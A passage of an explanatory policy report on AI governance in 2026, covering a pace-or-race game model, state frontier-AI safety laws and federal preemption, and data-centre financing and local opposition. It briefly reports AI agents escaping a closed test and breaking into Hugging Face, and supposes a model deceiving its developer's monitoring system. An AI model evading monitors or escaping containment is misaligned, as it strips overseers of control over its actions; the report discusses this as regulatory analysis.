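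Kaplan would also measure how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are more directly related to the dangers than loss is, but harder to reduce to a number that rivals would accept. Loss is also hard to compare between companies, since OpenAI calculates it on private code. A shared limit would require a common set of texts, kept secret so that nobody could train on them, and somebody trustworthy to hold it.

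### When pacing pays

Even a perfect measure would not give a lab a reason to respect the limit. A simple model with two labs helps show what would. Each lab chooses to pace or race, and the numbers represent how good the result is for that lab.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 3 | 2 |

If both labs pace, each gets a payoff of 4, because they stay in business and avoid a disaster. If both race, each gets 2. A lab that races alone gets 3, because it wins customers but raises the risk for everyone, including itself. The lab left behind gets 0.

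If the rival paces with probability p, pacing earns 4p on average, while racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is therefore better only when p exceeds two thirds. Neither lab wants to race, but each will if it doubts the other enough. Verification could solve the problem, because evaluators with permanent access to both labs could show each that the other was keeping its word.

If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would dominate a market worth trillions of dollars, racing earns 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. That is more than the 4p from pacing, whatever the chance p that the rival paces. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios sees between the labs. Both would be better off if both paced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. An evaluator who reports that the rival is pacing only tells a lab that it can safely get ahead.

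In the second case the labs need compulsion, meaning a penalty for racing that they cannot avoid by leaving the agreement. A penalty of more than 2 would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did. A penalty between 1 and 2 would work only if each lab were also confident enough that the other would pace. Neither the accord nor SAFA has such a penalty.

Verification alone might still work in the second case if the labs faced the same choice repeatedly. A lab that broke the agreement would get 5 instead of 4 once, but if its rival caught it and started racing too, it would get 2 instead of 4 in every later round. Most companies that expected to be around for long would keep the agreement. But a lab that expects recursive self-improvement to give it a permanent lead may think there will be no later rounds. The employees who signed the July statement were worried about this kind of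 acceleration.

The labs' behaviour fits either version. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A lab that always gained by racing would delay only if it thought the delay too short to matter. A lab's public support for pacing is weaker evidence, because in both versions a lab that intends to race does better if its rivals pace, and so has a reason to recommend pacing to them.

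Trust becomes harder with more labs. Suppose a lab has five rivals that decide independently, and that any one of them racing would ruin the benefits of pacing. In the first version, each rival would have to be at least 92 percent likely to pace for pacing to be the better choice. Trump's threats add a legal risk to joining a pact. If that risk lowers a lab's payoff by more than 1, racing becomes the better choice even in the first version, however well the labs verify each other.

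These numbers are invented, and real labs can slow down a little rather than choose between two extremes. Still, the model gives a reason to want both verification and compulsion, because nobody outside the labs can tell which version of it applies, and an unnecessary penalty would be very little burden to a law-abiding lab. Only a government could impose a penalty on every American lab, but it could let someone else choose the pace, such as a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to deliberate on the public's behalf.

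### The case for speed

Trump mainly argues that the United States is ahead of China and must stay ahead. If American labs slow down and Chinese ones do not, the dangerous technology will be built anyway, by developers who answer to an authoritarian government. That government could use it for cyberattacks, weapons and surveillance, and the United States might never catch up. According to Berkowitz, nobody in China was having a similar change of heart in September. The United States cannot enforce its penalties on Chinese labs, so forcing American labs to slow down would only replace a race between companies with one between countries.

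Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because after that Chinese projects "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". He thinks an agreement with China could allow a longer slowdown, and compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Dean Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. But it would be harder to verify than a missile treaty. Satellites could count missile silos, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre, and better methods can improve a model without any new construction.

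Competition with China is a good reason for American labs to keep a lead, but not necessarily to go as fast as they can. A country can use part of its lead to work on safety and still be ahead. The case for going faster also depends on whoever builds the most powerful model being able to control it, and in July OpenAI did not control its own. On the other hand, labs that use up their lead early will not have it later, when models are more dangerous and the extra time may be more useful.

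Delaying AI development can also harm people. OpenAI points out that AI is already helping researchers find treatments for diseases and helping to defend computer systems. Patients who die because a cure came late are as real as accident victims, even though nobody can identify them. A slowdown could also hurt people who never chose to invest in AI, since about 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about it, according to Axios. Pacing would not take away the models people already have, and it may take years to put those to full use. The harm therefore depends heavily on how long the delay lasts, since a few weeks of extra testing would do little damage but a limit that officials never dared to raise could do a great deal.

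Finally, the companies asking for limits would benefit from them, because a cap on capability makes it harder for others to overtake the leading labs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) says critics have long suspected Anthropic of wanting strict rules to "lock in its own dominance". The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of spreading fears that conveniently crush his competitors. Anthropic did not sign a July letter in support of open-weight models, which let smaller companies build on others' work, though it denied ever having sought to ban them. Sacks compares Amodei's plans to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite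 safety regulation.

Anthropic took up part of Sacks's challenge by delaying its own model, though it chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. Distrust of the companies is also a better argument against letting them set the limits than against having limits at all. Polls suggest that many Americans want limits. Austin cites one in which 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could catch up. Nick Rowley, the lawyer for the subscribers who sued the labs, objects to "private self-serving agreements" between the companies, but even his clients do not object to the companies asking Washington for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

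## State AI safety laws and the federal attempt to override them

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes frontier developers disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. President Trump and several members of Congress want federal law to override such laws. Since 2025 they have tried a moratorium, an executive order and two draft bills, but none had overturned any of the three laws by early December 2026.

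### The California bill that Newsom vetoed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of compute to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sued for up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

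OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make the rules about national security. Other opponents feared that developers would stop publishing open-weight models if they could be liable for how other people used them. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his own company, xAI.

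Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the law should consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. The first objection is hard to take at face value, because exactly a year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold. Large majorities in both houses had voted for the bill, but California's legislature has not overridden a governor's veto in more than four decades.

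Newsom also asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. Their final report, in June 2025, strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to match. A California Assembly analysis called the result a "light-touch approach" that did not prescribe particular standards. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that was too dangerous, whereas SB 53 requires them to explain how they decide whether to release it.

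### Three laws from one template

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of SB 53, often word for word. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The table compares the laws as enacted, using the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

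| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same | Same |
| Developers with full duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | The same as New York, with a yearly statement |
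| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

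These laws make some voluntary commitments binding. A developer writes its own safety framework and breaks the law if it does not follow it. It can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state therefore enforces the company's standard rather than setting its own. This requires little change from the leading labs, since the California and New York legislatures both noted that the major developers already published such frameworks. The laws require more of a company that had published less, or that might otherwise have dropped its framework when it became inconvenient.

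Smaller frontier developers, with revenue of $500 million or less, have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. But the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers. A well-funded lab with no revenue yet could therefore train a very powerful model and face no fine for failing to report an incident.

Both of the earlier laws were weakened before they reached their final form. In California, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a second California Assembly analysis. New York's legislature originally passed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the privacy association IAPP reported. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a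 version much closer to California's. It leaves out the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline and let a new office in its financial regulator add reporting requirements without new legislation.

Illinois restored the audit requirement, and from 2028 large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days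 of receiving it. An outside audit is better evidence than a developer's own account of its conduct, but the developer still chooses the auditor, and the audit checks whether the developer followed its framework without judging whether the framework was adequate.

### A serious incident in three states

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer with $600 million in revenue finds that a model it uses internally has been deceiving the company's monitoring system. The deception happened outside any test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely, so it is a "critical safety incident" under all three laws.

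1. If the company believes that someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to tell the police or another suitable authority.
2. By 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March it must report the incident to New York's new office. By the same time it must tell both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois when the incident happened, why it qualifies and what occurred.
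3. By 16 March it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.
4. It must also respond as its published framework promises, or it commits a separate violation.

If the company missed all three states' deadlines and had no earlier violations, the reporting penalties could come to $3 million, or half a percent of its revenue. None of the laws lets officials order the company to switch off the model or requires it to tell the public. The reports are exempt from freedom of information laws, and each state publishes only anonymised totals, so people would probably learn of the incident in early 2028 at the soonest, without learning whose model it was.

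The laws also leave out incidents that most people would call serious. SB 53 was already in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test and broke into Hugging Face. No deaths or injuries were reported, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it happened outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about each of those conditions, whereas a general duty to report any loss of control would clearly have applied.

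Only the state attorneys general can sue for these penalties. Members of the public can report an incident but cannot sue under these laws. In California and Illinois, a developer may not punish employees responsible for safety for telling the authorities about a serious danger. If an employee in California shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

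### Attempts to override the states

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can forbid states from regulating a subject, and a court can strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal one. Congress can set a floor, which leaves states free to adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. A president cannot normally override state law by executive order alone.

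In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, and a late compromise to shorten the ban to five years collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. That margin overstates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose.

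Republican leaders tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to add similar language to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome and withhold some broadband funding from states with those laws. It also asked officials to draft a federal law that would replace the states' rules. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. The order did not deter New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after it, and Illinois passed its own law in summer 2026.

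The task force would have difficulty winning a case against these three laws. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so a state law has little to conflict with. The order's main alternative argument is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. A state disclosure law that treats local and out-of-state developers alike looks easier to defend. The funding threat is open to a different challenge, because the Constitution gives Congress control of spending and Congress had just declined to attach such a condition to broadband money.

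Developers might have a stronger case under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. xAI made this argument in December 2025, when it sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Courts usually accept requirements to disclose facts about a product, such as its ingredients, more readily than requirements to state opinions. A company's assessment of its own catastrophic risks falls somewhere between fact and opinion.

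In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer groups also objected, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

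By September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for the Commerce Department, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would demand more of developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters account of the talks. The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government should have, and had published no text by mid-September.

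Congress had enacted neither draft by early December. Any bill it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, lapses and must be reintroduced.

### The other federal proposals of autumn 2026

Members of both parties proposed stricter plans that autumn. Kornbluh, who favours tough federal rules, described the main ones at the end of November.

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, want to require labs to report safety incidents to the federal government. Under a bill that Kornbluh credits to Beyer and Jacobs, government-assigned testers would also check each model before its release or broad internal use. Developers could not pick their own auditors, as they can in Illinois, and the testing would cover even models that a company never sells. Developers would be liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen,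 with heavier penalties for deliberate violations. The bill would set a minimum standard, so California could keep SB 53 or pass a stricter law.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want the biggest labs to maintain a working off switch for their most capable models. This would be cheap for a company that runs its models on computers it controls. But somebody has to notice the danger in time to use the switch, as OpenAI failed to do with its escaped agents in July. The switch also would not work on stolen or published copies of a model.

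Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, proposes sorting AI systems into hazard levels, much as laboratories classify germs by the precautions they need. The Commerce Department's standards institute, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels based on whether a system could help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or escape control. They would also set the safeguards for each level. Kelly would give them six months to publish the standards and would hold companies liable if they knowingly hid serious risks. His plan leaves the details to experts, who can revise them faster than Congress can pass a law. But the agencies answer to the president, and an administration that opposes regulation could set the levels so that few models reached the higher ones.

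Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have made the most restrictive proposal, a ban on recursive self-improvement. It would prohibit what many supporters of pacing fear most, without relying on a test that developers might learn to pass. But labs already use their models to write code and run experiments, so the law would have to limit how much of this work AI may do, and that limit would be hard to define. Most of this work happens inside the company, where only inspectors or whistleblowers could detect a violation. American law also could not stop a Chinese lab from pursuing recursive self-improvement.

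Newsom has received a second expert report that recommends much more than the first. According to Kornbluh, it would require labs to prove that their shutdown mechanisms work, let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model, and have state-licensed auditors oversee the largest labs continuously. Two of SB 1047's main requirements were a shutdown capability and yearly audits, and two years after the veto, the governor's own advisers proposed stricter versions of both. The report is only advisory, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what to do with it.

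### What the companies asked for

The largest technology companies have mostly wanted the federal government to make the rules, though they disagree about whether states should act in the meantime. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly pressed senators to keep that year's proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium as too blunt when AI was changing so fast. He wanted a federal transparency law instead.

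Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final votes. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a narrower version of that idea, letting developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the bill. IAPP sees heavy resistance from the technology industry and other businesses as one reason broader state AI laws have struggled.

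OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for New York's law when Hochul signed it, while still asking for a federal one. The law mostly required what they already did, so their support is weak evidence about how they would treat one that could stop a release, although Amodei has since proposed such a law himself. Companies and investors have also spent heavily on the campaigns of candidates who share their views.

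### One national rule or many state ones

Supporters of preemption have a strong argument. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily make another for Illinois, so in practice the strictest large state sets the rules for everyone. People in Ohio then have to live with rules made by California legislators they cannot vote for. Only the federal government has the classified information needed to judge whether a model could help build a weapon. If dozens of states passed their own laws, even a careful company could spend more time on paperwork than on safety. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) already describes the state laws as an "emerging patchwork".

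So far the California, New York and Illinois laws are compatible. A company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one framework can satisfy all three states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* notes that New York switched to a revenue-based definition of a large developer, which could make it easier to comply in several states. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from another law firm, Crowell, says the three states have created "essentially a national framework" without Congress. The laws would conflict only if one state required what another forbade. Duplication is more likely, for instance if California licensed its own auditors and Illinois refused to accept their work.

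State officials answer that Congress has had years to act. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he blamed federal politicians "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", as Capitol News Illinois reported. Newsom was milder in his signing statement for SB 53, presenting the law as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The state laws also make room for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three laws let developers meet at least their reporting duties by complying with equivalent federal rules. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

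States can also try out rules before the whole country adopts them. Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic argument in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". That condition does not hold here, because people everywhere would suffer if a weak law in California failed to prevent a catastrophe. The experiments are also not very informative, because the three laws are nearly the same, the incident reports are secret, and the first official summary is not due until January 2027. Illinois's audits are the main exception, since other states will be able to see whether the auditors find anything the companies had not disclosed.

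State politicians are also less supportive of local experimentation when cities want to write the rules. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Their reasons are much the same as Washington's for overriding state laws: one set of rules is easier to follow, and city councils have little expertise in AI.

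Whether preemption would make the public safer therefore depends mostly on what replaces the state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have replaced them with nothing. Obernolte and Trahan offered regular audits, and the senators offered a power no state has, to block releases. Giving up SB 53 for that power could be a good trade for people worried about catastrophe, but only if officials are willing to use it and use it fairly. If they were not, a federal ceiling would stop the states from stepping in. Under the floor that Beyer and Jacobs propose, a state could still pass a stricter law.

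## Data centres: who pays for them and who can refuse them

California and Illinois do not let their cities write safety rules for frontier models, but a city or township can often refuse to host the data centres that train them. In November 2026 voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. At the time, technology companies were on course to borrow more than twice as much to build data centres as they had in 2025.

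An AI data centre can need a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. It also needs hundreds of acres, new power lines and, depending on how it cools its chips, a lot of water. Data centres worldwide used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while total electricity demand rose 3 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures that Daly cites. Local boards control land use, and state regulators approve most utilities' prices. Developers therefore need public bodies to approve their data centres, even though nobody licenses their models.

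### Private money

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, most of it in data centres and chips. Much of the money is profit from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, and executives can spend it without asking a lender. But borrowing is growing fast. The Bank of England estimated that the large cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

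Outside investors often pay through a company set up for a single project. It borrows money, builds the data centre and leases it to a technology company, whose promise to pay rent reassures the lenders. Meta financed a campus in Louisiana this way in 2025, with the investment firm Blue Owl taking an 80 percent stake. The debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, although Meta guaranteed part of the site's value. The Bank thinks the hyperscalers owe more than $4 trillion, counting such commitments as well as ordinary debt.

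Some of the investors are foreign governments. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, was among the first backers of OpenAI's Stargate project. It also joined a group that agreed in 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for $40 billion, partly with money from state funds in Kuwait and Singapore.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Nvidia, for example, has invested in OpenAI, which spends heavily on Nvidia's chips. If investors came to expect less revenue from AI, chip orders, share prices and tenants' ability to pay rent on data centres could fall together, and lenders might not know which of their borrowers were exposed. In one week of November, Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Prices partly recovered and other markets were mostly unaffected,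 but the Bank warned that a more severe shock could spread to government debt.

The Bank of England credits AI investment with supporting global growth, but thinks the amount of borrowing behind it may be raising interest rates around the world. If so, governments and people with mortgages are helping to pay for data centres they never agreed to finance. The Bank can make British lenders hold more capital but cannot stop an American company from issuing bonds.

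### Public money and public endorsement

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The companies said they would invest up to $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI. Those three companies and MGX were to provide the initial money, with none coming from the federal government. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help them build power plants. His endorsement made a corporate project look like national policy, although Congress had not voted on it.

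Other kinds of support do cost the public something, or may do later:

| Support | Example | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
| State tax exemption | Virginia does not charge sales tax on data-centre equipment | About $928 million of lost revenue in the 2023 fiscal year |
| Federal tax deduction | Since 2025, companies can again deduct the full cost of servers in the year they buy them | The government receives the tax later |
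| Federal loan | $1 billion in 2025 to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft will buy | A loss if the owner cannot repay |
| Federal land | The Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres in 2025 | Other possible uses of the land |
| Faster permits | A July 2025 executive order for large data centres | No payment, but less time to study environmental damage |

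Legislatures usually vote on a tax exemption once, and every qualifying project can then claim it. The cost can grow far beyond what legislators expected. Texas raised its estimate of the exemption's cost for a single year from $130 million to $1 billion.

The Genesis Mission combines public and private money. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and told the Energy Department to join its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. The department relies on Congress to fund the mission, and it announced $320 million of investments that December. In a related $1 billion partnership, the chipmaker AMD and other companies supply computers and capital, the department hosts the computers, and both sides use them.

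The government also took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, money it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. It agreed to take no board seat and, with limited exceptions, to vote as the board recommends. That November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. She backed away from the idea after an outcry, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres. A guarantee requires no government spending unless the borrower fails, but in a crash taxpayers would cover losses on projects whose profits would have gone to investors.

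### One project in Michigan

Stargate involves public money at the local level. One of its sites is in Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,000 people in Michigan, where the property company Related is building a data centre for Oracle and its customer OpenAI. The project needed several approvals:

1. The township's elected board had to rezone farmland for industry.
2. The state environment department had to permit work that affected wetlands.
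3. The Michigan Public Service Commission, whose three members the governor appoints, had to approve the electricity contracts.
4. The township board had to vote again on a cut in property tax, which also needs approval from the State Tax Commission.

In September 2025 the board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning. Related sued within days, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding data centres. Michigan law generally forbids a community from completely banning a type of land use if there is a demonstrated need for it. The board settled in October rather than risk losing, and a court order let the project go ahead. In return the township got noise limits, a cooling system that reuses its water, and about $14 million for fire services, farmland protection and other local purposes.

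Investors could refuse too. Blue Owl declined to finance the site in December 2025, but Related went ahead without it.

By July 2026 the project's estimated value had grown from $4.8 billion to $43 billion. The court order required the township to halve the project's property tax for 12 years, which would now save the project $147 million a year. Gardner (2026), in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*, describes this as apparently the largest local tax cut in the state's history. On 14 July residents spoke against the project for nearly two hours. The township supervisor, Tom Hammond, told them that refusing the cut to stop the development would violate the order (Gardner, 2026, *Massive data center wins local tax break*).

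As a compromise, the board voted unanimously to base the tax cut on the original $4.8 billion (Lee 2026, *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*). That would have made the cut worth less than $20 million a year. Three days later the board reversed itself and granted the cut on the full $43 billion (Meerschaert 2026, *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle*).

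Related has promised about 450 permanent jobs at the site, so the full cut comes to roughly $327,000 per job per year, compared with less than $45,000 under the compromise. Michigan created such cuts for factories, which employ far more people. A 2025 law also gives data centres a separate exemption from state use tax. But half the tax would still bring in about $147 million a year, at least until the equipment loses value, and the farmland would have brought in very little.

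A resident's lawyer asked the State Tax Commission in August to stop the Saline data centre's tax cut, arguing that the township had skipped required steps (Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026)). A win would change only who pays how much tax, and construction had been under way since at least June.

### What happens to electricity bills

The local utility, DTE, asked Michigan's Public Service Commission to approve its contracts with the Saline data centre without a full hearing. The commission agreed in December 2025, on condition that DTE would not charge other customers for any cost the data centre failed to cover. The state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, objected that DTE had kept much of the contracts secret, so outsiders could not check how well they protected other customers.

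A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $4 billion a year and sells 40 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data centre then buys another 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $600 million a year in fixed costs, the utility spreads $4.6 billion over 50 billion kilowatt-hours, and the charge falls to 9.2 cents for everyone. If serving it adds $1.5 billion, the charge rises to 11 cents unless the data centre pays the difference. The risk to other customers is greatest when the utility builds power plants for a data centre that leaves after a few years, because the utility still has to cover the cost of the plants.

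Utilities point to the first possibility, and Nessel worries about the second. In September 2026 she warned that customers might have to pay for infrastructure serving a different project, a one-gigawatt Google data centre in Van Buren Township (Allnutt, 2026, *DTE wants approval for Google data center power contracts*). Regulators approved DTE's contracts for the data centre about three weeks later (Allnutt, 2026, *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center*). Regulators normally let utilities earn a return on what they build, so utilities are not neutral judges of the risk.

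### Refusals across the country

Other communities have been more successful than Saline. Data Center Watch (2026), a research group that tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. In the second quarter it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, and 843 opposition groups in 49 states, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

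Many delayed projects will still go ahead, so cancellations better measure what opponents have stopped. The climate company Relae found 16 cancellations after local opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Together the 16 were worth about $64 billion (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

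States have begun to intervene as well. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on new data centres. For up to a year, it halts those that need more than 50 megawatts while officials write rules to protect the environment and the power grid (ABC7 San Francisco, *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Hochul also wants developers to contribute to grid upgrades and the state to reconsider their tax incentives (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Legislators in 14 states have proposed restrictions on new data centres. Maine's legislature had already approved a moratorium before New York's, but the state's governor vetoed it.

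The ballot measures of 3 November gave voters a more direct say. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists the results:

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, for example on large data centres only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| New zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
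| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning or other approval for a particular site | 6 | Rejected |
| Stricter review of certain developments | 1 | Rejected |

Only the last result, in Harwood, North Dakota, favoured the industry. Grove City, Ohio, will now need voter approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres, uses more than 20 megawatts of electricity or needs more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. The results are a poor guide to national opinion, because such measures mostly reach the ballot where a data centre is already controversial, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. Data centres also became an issue in that autumn's election campaigns.

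### The arguments over building

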